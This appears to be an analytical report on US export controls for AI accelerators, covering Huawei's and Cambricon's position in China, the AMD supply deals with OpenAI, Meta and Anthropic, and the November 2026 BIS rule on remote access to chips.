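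Beijing is keeping the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong out of the mainland. By the same measure, they have between 1.3 and 2.7 times the computing power of all the Ascend chips that Huawei, China's largest chipmaker, shipped in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies can still use chips they hold outside the mainland, so they lose less than mainland data centres do.

Huawei's chips also perform worse in practice than their theoretical speed implies. DeepSeek's engineers reportedly got about 60% of an H100's inference performance from a 910C, and training is harder. Huawei's software, CANN, is younger than Nvidia's CUDA, and fewer engineers know it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia for training while keeping the Ascend chips for inference.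 Under Beijing's H200 policy, officials likewise wanted companies to use the imported chips for training and Chinese processors for inference, according to the AsiaOne report.

Huawei's chips provide far less computing power than Nvidia's worldwide output. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire (2025) estimated that Huawei's total would equal 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output grows in this projection, but Nvidia makes more chips each year and moves them to better manufacturing processes, while SMIC's processes improve little. The forecast relies on Huawei's published plans, which the company might exceed.

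### Whether export controls created Nvidia's Chinese rivals

Huang argued against the controls throughout his last years as Nvidia's chief executive, before resigning in November 2026. He said the US had forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. He had an obvious interest in this argument, though it may still be right. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes his interview with the Associated Press: "We had about 95% market share, and so we were competing just fine."

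The Chinese suppliers are older than the controls on accelerators. Cambricon and the joint venture behind Hygon's processors both date from 2016. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, the same year Alibaba set up T-Head, and Moore Threads was founded in 2020. The policy of replacing foreign chips is older still. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and its 2015 industrial plan came with targets for self-sufficiency. Before October 2022, China had the designers, the money and the intention to replace foreign chips, but it lacked large customers willing to put up with worse chips and unfamiliar software.

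If the controls of 2022 supplied those customers, sales should have risen soon afterwards. Cambricon is the best company to check this on, because it sells little except accelerators and publishes accounts:

| Year | Cambricon's revenue (billion yuan) | What American vendors could sell |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.72 | All accelerators |
| 2022 | 0.73 | A100 until autumn, then A800 |
| 2023 | 0.71 | A800 and H800 until October |
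| 2024 | 1.17 | H20 and MI308 |
| 2025 | 6.0 to 7.0, forecast | H20 and MI308 until April, then under licence |

Cambricon's revenue was flat for two years. The company was added to the Entity List in that time, which hurt its supply, but demand was also weak because Nvidia kept selling chips made for China that were better than anything local. Revenue jumped in 2025, alongside the H20 ban, Beijing's guidance against American chips and a boom in Chinese AI services after the success of DeepSeek's models. One company's accounts are not enough to separate these causes, but they suggest that Huang's argument fits the sudden restriction of April 2025 much better than the 2022 controls, under which Nvidia still did good business. Nvidia even shipped more chips to China in 2025 than in 2024, by IDC's count.

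The argument has another problem from August 2025 onward. Washington was again willing to license the H20, and later the much faster H200, but Chinese officials kept most of these chips out. Beijing is therefore responsible for any business Huawei has won from buyers who would have taken those H200s. Huang could answer that Beijing would not give up these chips if Washington had never shown that it could cut off supply overnight, and that answer has some merit. A purchasing manager who had watched Washington ban the H20 and allow it again within four months would conclude that US supply was unreliable without any guidance from the government. But a government that had spent a decade trying to replace foreign chips would probably have started to protect its own chipmakers anyway, once their products were good enough to use.

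Export controls on equipment, memory and foreign factories hold Chinese chip makers back, while those on accelerators protect them from competition. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019, accounting for about 14% of its revenue, and without the 2020 rule it could have had Ascend chips made on the same processes as Nvidia's. Huang's account leaves out that a Huawei with full access to TSMC and Korean memory might well have been a more dangerous competitor to Nvidia and AMD than today's protected Huawei.

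Research on patents partly supports him. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, used patents from both countries to measure how much each country draws on the other's technology in each field. In fields where the two had decoupled further, Chinese firms produced more patents but had lower productivity and market value. This result is a correlation, and the data cover roughly the first two decades of the century, before the accelerator controls. It is consistent with companies cut off from foreign technology doing a lot of research to replace what they could previously buy.

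Research spending has not surged since 2022 at Huawei or Cambricon, the two companies where one would most expect it. Huawei spent 161.5 billion yuan on research in 2022 and 179.7 billion in 2024, an increase of 5.5% a year, compared with 7% a year between 2019 and 2022. These totals include phones, networks and cars, so spending on Ascend chips could have risen much faster. Cambricon, which has no such other businesses, cut research spending from 1.52 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.12 billion in 2023, the first full year after BIS listed it, and raised it only to 1.22 billion in 2024.

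## Why large buyers want a second supplier, and whether export controls are a cause

Chinese companies turned to Huawei and other domestic makers after the US and Chinese governments restricted their access to American chips. The largest American AI companies also signed contracts for gigawatts of accelerators from AMD and Google, although no export rule kept them from buying Nvidia's. If export controls caused part of that American demand, they gave Nvidia's rivals some sales at home to offset those they lost in China. Otherwise, the rivals would have won these customers anyway for ordinary commercial reasons.

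### What a second supplier is worth to a buyer

A buyer that depends on one vendor has to wait when that vendor runs short. A second vendor with its own reserved factory capacity can fill part of the order, but it only protects the buyer against problems that the two vendors don't share. AMD could still deliver if a design fault delayed Nvidia's latest system, but an earthquake in Taiwan would delay both companies' deliveries because TSMC makes their chips. Hampden (2026), in *Nvidia Implications on Supply Chains*, warns that an alternative supplier may offer little protection if it relies on the same manufacturing capacity.

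A second supplier can also give the buyer bargaining power. An AI company whose models already run on AMD's chips can credibly threaten to place its next order with AMD. The threat is weaker in a shortage, when Nvidia can sell the same chips to another customer. Nvidia's accounts show no sign that it has had to cut prices. Its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026, the period in which AMD signed its largest deals, according to NVIDIA (2026). Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But Nvidia is also launching a new generation of chips, Vera Rubin, so a lower margin would not by itself be evidence of competition.

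Buyers have to weigh these gains against the work of moving their software. Their engineers must rewrite low-level routines, check that the models still give the right answers, and learn to run and repair a second kind of machine. They repeat some of this work for each new generation of chips. The amount of work may be falling, because AI models can now do much of the programming. As part of their July 2026 agreement, AMD and Anthropic are using Anthropic's model Claude to tune workloads for AMD's accelerators and speed up development of AMD's ROCm software.

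### How large an order has to be

Whether adding a second supplier pays off depends mainly on the size of the order, because most of the switching cost is fixed. Suppose the leading vendor can supply all of a buyer's accelerators at $40,000 each, but is short of capacity and would deliver 10% of them six months late. Each late chip would cost the buyer $10,000 in lost business.

The buyer could instead take a quarter of its chips from a second vendor at $34,000. To keep the rest of the order, the leading vendor cuts its price by $400. Because it now has fewer chips to deliver to this buyer, only 4% of the combined order arrives late. Averaged over the whole order, the buyer saves:

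| Source of the saving | Calculation | Saving per chip ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips from the second vendor | 25% × $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Discount from the leading vendor | 75% × $400 | $300 |
| Fewer late deliveries | 6% × $10,000 | $600 |
| Total | | $2,400 |

If moving the software costs $120 million, then:

Break-even order = $120 million ÷ $2,400 = 50,000 chips

A buyer of 10,000 chips would save $24 million but lose $96 million overall, while a buyer of 500,000 would gain almost $1.1 billion overall. All these figures are invented, but they illustrate why a few very large companies account for most of the demand for a second supplier.

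The result depends heavily on how well the second vendor's chips work in practice. If they do 15% less useful work than the leading vendor's, their price advantage disappears, since $34,000 divided by 0.85 is $40,000. The saving then drops to $900 per chip, and the break-even order rises to about 133,000 chips. If AI tools halve the cost of moving the software, the original break-even order falls to 25,000.

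The gain from fewer delays also depends on the leading vendor being short of chips. If both vendors had the same chance of a delay, splitting the order would not reduce the average number of late chips. It would only make it less likely that all the chips arrived late, which may still be worth paying for if the buyer has promised capacity to customers.

### The deals

AMD's agreements with American AI companies cover far more chips than any plausible break-even point. The companies state the size of these agreements in gigawatts of electrical power needed to run the equipment. Assuming each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, one gigawatt runs about 500,000 chips.

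| Buyer | Announced | Size | First deployment | Financial terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 accelerators, then more from 2027 | 2026 | None disclosed |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | First half of 2027 | AMD to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |
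| Microsoft | By August 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None disclosed |

AMD will supply OpenAI with several generations of Instinct accelerators, starting with the MI450 (AMD, 2025). Meta's agreement, which AMD announced four months later, begins with a version of the MI450 customised for Meta's models (AMD, 2026). Anthropic and Microsoft are buying Helios, a complete rack of AMD accelerators, processors and networking. The Oracle figure comes from AMD's marketing material, which gives the number of chips but no power or price.

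A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, which for OpenAI is $0.01 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and AMD announce multibillion-dollar partnership*. OpenAI earns the right in stages as it deploys more AMD equipment and as AMD's share price reaches set levels. *OpenAI's latest multi-billion dollar chip deal would give it six gigawatts* valued the full 160 million shares at more than $35 billion at the time and reported that the highest share-price target was $600. At that price, the shares would be worth $96 billion.

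In effect, AMD is offering a large discount, paid in its own shares. Tom's Hardware estimated that the six gigawatts could be worth more than $60 billion. Shares worth $35 billion would return 58% of OpenAI's spending if it spends $60 billion, and 29% if it spends twice that. The discount could be much smaller, because OpenAI gets only part of the shares if AMD's share price does not rise enough. The two warrants together could dilute AMD's other shareholders by adding 320 million shares to about 1.63 billion, an increase of about a fifth. Blackwood reports that the value AMD assigns to its customers' warrants changed by $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a change included in AMD's reported profit.

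In the Anthropic deal, the equity goes the other way, with AMD buying shares in its customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. This is a milder concession than giving away its own shares, because AMD gets equity for its cash. AMD also put $1 billion into Meta's share offering in October 2026, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*. Nvidia invested in the same offering. A buyer that can get both vendors to finance it has bargaining power, even if neither has visibly cut its prices.

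Google is also becoming a second supplier. It has long rented out its TPUs through its cloud service, and Anthropic has now signed an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027. Wccftech's *AMD’s Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer* quotes Anthropic's announcement, which does not specify who will own the chips. At two gigawatts or more, the agreement is at least as large as Anthropic's deal with AMD. Anthropic also uses Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it has four suppliers.

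### How much business has moved

These contracts are still mostly unfulfilled. AMD's data-centre revenue, including server processors, was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's, including networking equipment, was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, almost 13 times as much. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by $18.6 billion from the previous quarter, more than twice AMD's total data-centre revenue.

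AMD's data-centre revenue did not gain on Nvidia's over the year either, rising 97% while Nvidia's rose 110%. But the new deals had hardly begun to add to AMD's revenue. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Lisa Su told analysts on a call AMD had started shipping the MI455X, the main chip of the MI450 series, in volume during that quarter. When an analyst asked about roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027, Su replied that AMD and its customers had already settled which data centres the chips would go to. At $10 billion to $20 billion a gigawatt, those deployments would bring in $30 billion to $60 billion of sales, compared with about $430 billion a year at the current rate for Nvidia's data-centre business, which is still growing.

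Nvidia's sales fit the idea that the largest buyers are the ones diversifying. Nvidia earned $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers, which operate the biggest data centres, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group rose 195%, while the division's total growth implies that sales to hyperscale customers rose about 71%. Some of the difference may be due to large companies using their own chips and AMD's, and some to the rapid growth of new AI cloud companies, which started from a much lower base.

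### The claim that controls create this demand

Several commentators argue that export controls are pushing buyers away from Nvidia. Castellano (2026) makes the boldest version of this argument, about China, in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, writing that the restrictions may be "handing Huawei, Cambricon and others the one thing subsidies never could".

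Hampden, an executive at the procurement consultancy Proxima, extends the argument to buyers elsewhere. He expects tighter checks on who buys AI chips and where they end up, even without new rules, and advises companies not to become "overly dependent on a single technology provider or route to supply". Proxima sells this kind of advice. Besides regulation, Hampden cites scarce memory and packaging as reasons to diversify.

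Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign chipmakers would benefit from the bill, which would require American chipmakers to offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. It says the bill would reveal the American companies' plans to foreign rivals, who could use the information when negotiating with the same buyers.

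The strongest argument that export controls lead large buyers to seek a second supplier is that they make it risky to rely on one vendor. A company that builds a data centre around one vendor's chips depends on that vendor for years. During that time, the US government may restrict the vendor's products overnight, as it did in August 2022 and April 2025, or attach new conditions to their use. The vendor may also stop shipments itself for fear of breaking the rules. Porting software takes many months, so a buyer who looks for an alternative only after a restriction starts too late. Even a small chance of losing access could therefore justify the cost of a second supplier.

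### How controls help and hurt Nvidia's rivals

The argument concentrates on uncertainty, but export controls also affect Nvidia's rivals through the supply of chips. When Nvidia cannot sell to China, it can use the same factory capacity to supply other customers, who then need AMD less. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the faster B200s for American customers, because both chips use the same type of high-bandwidth memory. Together, those B200s would have 1.7 times the processing performance of the 100,000 H200s.

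Nvidia's behaviour in early 2026 supports the estimate. It had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by March, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing's approval and moved the capacity to Vera Rubin chips for American customers. By the think tank's ratio, the capacity used for those H200s could have made up to 190,000 B200s for American buyers, which would need nearly 0.4 gigawatts at 2 kilowatts each. If Nvidia had produced the million H200s that the January rule could allow, according to the study, American buyers would have lost about 1.5 gigawatts of chips. That is half of what AMD's customers plan to install in 2027. A strict ban on sales to China could therefore leave more Nvidia chips for American buyers and take some business away from AMD.

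CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* reports Nvidia's assurance that foreign sales take nothing away from American buyers. It also cites Michael Kratsios, a White House official, who saw no chip shortage in July 2025, though by 2026 a shortage was hard to deny. The Institute for Progress partly agrees with Nvidia. It found only weak evidence that exporting H200s already in stock would deprive American buyers, because most of them had moved on to newer models, but much stronger evidence that exporting newly produced chips would.

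Nvidia has not cut its orders and freed factory capacity, a change that Hampden suggests could benefit AMD. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion even though its forecast assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China.

Controls also cost Nvidia more money than AMD. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* puts China's share of 2024 revenue at 13% for Nvidia, or about $17 billion, and 24% for AMD, or about $6 billion. Much of AMD's share came from processors for ordinary computers, which the accelerator controls do not cover. Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese market, but the loss has not forced it to cut spending on new products, which could have helped a rival. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% in the year to October 2026.

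The only remaining way controls could bring AMD new customers is through uncertainty, but AMD is subject to the same rules as Nvidia. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that Washington cuts a buyer off from Nvidia. If it decided separately about AMD, with the same odds, adding AMD as a supplier would reduce the buyer's chance of losing all its supply from 10% to 1%. If it always restricts both together, the chance stays at 10%, and spending money to port software to AMD's chips does nothing to reduce it. The government restricted both companies at the same time in August 2022 and again in April 2025. Buying from AMD therefore protects a customer against Nvidia's prices, delays and design faults, but gives it little protection against the loss of a licence.

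### Whether the deals fit the claim

If export controls were driving diversification, the buyers most exposed to licensing should be diversifying most, and they should prefer suppliers that US law cannot easily reach. Chinese companies have done both. *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) describes their shift to domestic accelerators, which does not help AMD. However, pressure from Beijing is partly responsible for that shift.

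OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle, AMD's five big customers, are all American companies and need no export licence to install chips in the United States. They have some exposure to the controls through data centres abroad and, for the cloud companies, through Chinese clients. Choosing AMD does not reduce that exposure, because the licence requirements depend on a chip's performance and destination, regardless of who makes it. Some buyers in the Gulf and Asia do need licences, including the Saudi company Humain, which AMD lists as a Helios customer. But they too are choosing between American vendors.

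Some buyers in Europe or the Gulf may want a chip supplier outside US reach and be unable to find one. Korean and European designers that use TSMC fall under the foreign direct product rule, Chinese makers cannot meet demand at home, and BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips may break US law. The absence of purchases from suppliers outside US reach is therefore only limited evidence that export controls are not a cause of the demand for a second supplier.

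Large buyers began looking for alternatives to Nvidia before the export controls, though the controls could still have made the search more urgent. Google began using its own TPUs in 2015 and Amazon announced Trainium in 2020, years before the United States restricted any accelerator sales to China. Both companies wanted cheaper computing power and less dependence on outside vendors. OpenAI's collaboration with AMD began with the MI300X, which AMD launched in December 2023, more than a year before the export-control letters of April 2025.

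The buyers' public explanations also cite the need for varied hardware and more capacity. Mark Zuckerberg described the AMD deal as a step towards diversifying Meta's computing and getting "efficient inference compute". Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company was "securing the capacity we need" and could match each workload to the most suitable hardware. None of the statements in the announcements of the three gigawatt-scale deals mentions export controls as a reason to buy from AMD, though the legal notices in AMD's announcements list export regulations as a risk to its business. The omission is weak evidence, because companies that deal with Washington have little reason to complain about its rules in a press release.

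The best remaining argument for the claim is that Nvidia and AMD can carry different risks under the same rules. By November 2026, Nvidia was under much more scrutiny than AMD over chips reaching China through third countries. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cited a Korean news report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The paper also says that Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order.

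A data-centre operator in one of those countries has a good reason to ask AMD for a quote, because this risk is specific to one vendor and a second supplier does protect against it. AMD signed all of its gigawatt deals before these reports, so the reports cannot be the reason for those deals. They could bring AMD new customers in 2027 if it is willing to ship where Nvidia is not. It may not be, since the same law would hold AMD responsible if its chips reached prohibited buyers.

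### Scarcity, price and the cost of inference

Large buyers want a second supplier more because of scarcity than because of export licensing. According to the Institute for Progress, TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometre production was three times its capacity. Micron could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand for memory. The typical rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, although older chips usually get cheaper.

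In such a market, large companies buy from every vendor that can deliver. OpenAI added AMD as a supplier while keeping Nvidia. Thurrott's *AMD and OpenAI Announce Strategic Partnership* notes that the AMD deal came two weeks after a plan to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia investing $100 billion in OpenAI. A company mainly afraid of losing access to Nvidia would hardly have committed to it on that scale then.

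A shortage can help a vendor only if it has chips to sell. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity for 2026, and that TSMC could not give Google all the packaging it asked for. AMD competes for the same capacity. According to Wheatley, Su said after an October 2026 visit to Taiwan that AMD would substantially increase its supply in the coming year.

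But a shortage alone does not explain the warrants. If OpenAI had been desperate for any chip, AMD would not have needed to offer it a tenth of the company. The size of the offer suggests that in October 2025 large buyers still considered AMD's chips risky, because of the software or because AMD had never delivered systems of this kind, and wanted compensation for the risk. Anthropic received no warrant nine months later. By then the shortage had worsened and AMD had two large customers to cite, and either change could have strengthened AMD's bargaining position. Anthropic may also have preferred the cash.

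The cost of inference also gives buyers a reason to want a second supplier. A company can divide inference among many small groups of chips, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips to work closely together, so a fault in unfamiliar software does more damage in training. Inference also continues for as long as people use the service, so a small saving on each answer adds up. AMD therefore advertises Helios by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that it produces per dollar. Microsoft is buying Helios to run frontier models on Azure, its cloud service. The Institute for Progress expects inference to take up to two thirds of all AI computing in 2026. Anthropic's deal covers training as well, so inference is only part of the explanation.

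Export controls may still have influenced the seller in these deals. AMD lost most of its MI308 sales to China in 2025, which gave it another reason to win large customers at home and offer them generous terms. But the lost sales were $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, at most 3% of the lower estimate of what OpenAI will spend. AMD would have wanted OpenAI as a customer whether or not it could sell to China.

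## Licensing and competition in countries other than China

AMD needs no export licence for chips that OpenAI or Meta installs in the United States, but it may need one for an order from Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. The US government has changed the rules for such countries repeatedly since January 2025. Each version has treated chipmakers alike but customers differently, depending mainly on where a data centre's owner has its headquarters and who rents the computing power.

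### The country quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule

At the end of 2024, exporters needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to China, the other arms-embargoed countries and a further group that included the Gulf states. In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the requirement to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three groups:

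| Countries | What the rule allowed |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unlimited purchases |
| Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states | Licences within a national quota |
| China and other arms-embargoed countries, and Macau | Licences only in exceptional cases |

The quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per company per year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count toward the quota.

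Large operators could avoid the quota by becoming "validated end users", companies whose security BIS had approved in advance. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a universal version, which let them build in most countries if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the allied group and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Companies from the middle group could apply for a national version, which gave each its own allowance, rising to about 5.1 billion TPP per country by the end of 2027. BIS said in an FAQ that chips for either kind of company would not count against the host country's quota, while chips sold under an ordinary licence would.

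A Malaysian cloud company without this status would therefore have shared 50,000 chips with every other local buyer, while Microsoft could have built data centers in Malaysia under a separate limit. The rule was close to neutral between chipmakers. A country that spent its whole quota on Nvidia's H200 could have bought about 49,900 chips, against 37,800 of AMD's MI325X, because the AMD chip has a higher TPP. The H200s would have had about 6% more total memory bandwidth but 27% less memory capacity, so the better choice would have depended on the models the buyer wanted to run.

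### Eighteen months without a replacement

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule's terms, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, Malaysian and Singaporean companies could import the newest accelerators without a licence, and billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, AsiaOne reported.

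Exporters were unsure whether Chinese companies abroad still needed a licence for the most powerful chips. The Diffusion Rule had moved this older requirement to a different section of the regulations in January 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had then stopped enforcing the rule's new compliance requirements. On 31 May 2026, BIS said the licence requirement had applied all along, but it let bona fide operators of existing data centres keep using their chips "until further notice". Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* advised companies that had interpreted the pause too broadly to review their recent sales, and noted that BIS had pointed them to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

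The guidance covered chips that a Chinese company received, but not chips that it rented from someone else. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion. In it, BIS concluded that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, a view it reaffirmed in 2014. The regulations govern goods, software and technology, and a customer who sends data to a computer in Malaysia and gets results back receives none of the hardware.

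### Megaspeed and Nvidia's influence

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Renting out the chips was legal. US officials suspect that some of the chips were also physically moved to China, which would have been illegal, but Megaspeed maintains that it follows US export law.

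Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed in November 2026 that four agencies had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so. Jensen Huang had by then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and the government released the remote-access rule days later. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took the rule's unusual authorship, by the Treasury and the National Security Council, as a sign that Commerce had resisted it to the end. But officials had been working on the idea for some time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that publishing the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal therefore probably influenced the rule's timing more than its content.

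Before he resigned, Huang had lobbied President Trump to keep controls loose, arguing that American companies should compete with Chinese ones abroad. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the revelations had cast doubt on this argument and that policy was moving towards tighter controls. That shift may not last, since Trump said that both the friendly and the hostile view of China were acceptable and that he would not mind seeing Huang return. Nanos and colleagues noted that Huang was chief executive again by 4 December, but they expected no return to the old policy.

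If Nvidia's influence has shrunk, AMD does not obviously benefit. In August 2025 BIS approved AMD's MI308 at the same time as Nvidia's H20, so AMD has probably benefited from Nvidia's lobbying, and tighter rules would hurt both companies.

### The rule of November 2026

Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, a chip supplier still needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Renting out a computer does not itself require a licence. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions. The location of the data centre makes no difference unless it is in the United States, because a sale within the country is not an export.

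The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 333 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or fewer than five of its 72-chip Blackwell racks. For Cerebras, it equals between 6 and 60 wafers, depending on how much of the advertised speed counts. In 8-bit arithmetic, the threshold is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 40% of that peak, a Chinese company would need more than five years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in a very large training run. The threshold thus allows companies to do research and run models on a modest scale, but prevents frontier training in any one place.

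A company cannot avoid the licence threshold by spreading the work over several sites that operate as one. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds up "linked data centres", facilities that share resources and balance workloads between them. The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 MI325Xs and rents 400 of them to a Chinese developer, which comes to 8.4 million TPP. If it later rents out 200 more, the total rises to 12.6 million and the operator itself needs a licence, even though AMD shipped the chips lawfully long before.

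The Bureau of Industry and Security judges these applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show a user, because it considers them less of a security threat. Presumably, a company like ByteDance could therefore keep its recommendation systems on rented chips in Malaysia but would need licensed capacity to train its language models there.

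Operators that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The period ends on 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The wording suggests that BIS has more power over an operator's next shipment than over chips the operator already owns. But Morrison Foerster warn that the rule also contains contestable assertions about the legality of earlier deployments.

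A separate part of the rule concerns the destination of the chips. Exporters now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, whoever the end customer is. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the exemption depends on monthly reports. The Gulf states keep the licence requirement they have had since 2023, which has no such exemption. For the most powerful chips, this gives the following results:

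| Buyer | Place of installation | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Malaysia | No, if the monthly reports are filed |
| Malaysian cloud company | Malaysia | Yes |
| Japanese cloud company | Malaysia | Yes |
| Malaysian cloud company | Japan | Only if Chinese companies rent more than the threshold |
| American cloud company | Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Any country except the US | Yes |

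The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions on governments that tolerate evasion, or to lower their status in the export control system. A vendor planning a large sale elsewhere in Southeast Asia has to allow for the chance that the sale will need a licence by the time the chips are ready.

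### Chip designers without approval

The rule also makes it harder for companies in these countries to design their own accelerators. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS told factories and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip made on a process of 16 nanometres or less is a controlled AI chip. A designer could avoid this presumption if BIS had approved it or if it counted as "authorised", a provisional status for companies from allied countries. Otherwise, the chip could escape the presumption if the factory packaged it and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if a packaging company on an approved list confirmed the count.

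According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, designers can no longer use the transistor count if they or their ultimate parent are based in the five countries, or in countries that already faced a licence requirement, such as China and the Gulf states. They now need approved or authorised status. The purpose is to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Singapore from splitting an AI chip into smaller dies and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese factories. The report adds that small designers without approved status had been the main users of the old exception, and that six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean and could lose business.

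Genuine start-ups will also bear some of this burden. A Singaporean company with a new inference chip must now get BIS's approval before TSMC can treat the chip as an ordinary product, while a rival in California does not face the same obstacle. This protects all established American vendors, including AMD, from competitors that might otherwise have appealed to Asian buyers.

### Who gains from the rule

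No vendor has yet reported a full quarter under the rule, so any view of who gains is an inference from the rule's terms and two weeks of market news.

American cloud companies have the clearest advantage. A bank in Jakarta can rent nearby computing power from Amazon or an Indonesian provider, but only the Indonesian provider needs a licence to add chips. Google and Amazon have this advantage because their headquarters are in the United States, and Microsoft can install Nvidia's chips in Malaysia on the same terms. But a customer who moves from a local cloud that uses Nvidia chips to Amazon or Google may well end up using Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs. To that extent, the rule helps the cloud companies' own chips at Nvidia's expense. The rule also restricts the cloud companies, whose foreign data centres need a licence before they can serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

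AMD's position is harder to judge. A vendor with few sales in the five countries has little to lose there, and Nvidia had far more to lose than AMD through companies like Megaspeed. How much more is unknown, because AMD does not publish accelerator sales by country and Nvidia's figures by country can be misleading. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia booked 18% of its revenue to Singapore, where many customers have their invoices sent, but shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue.

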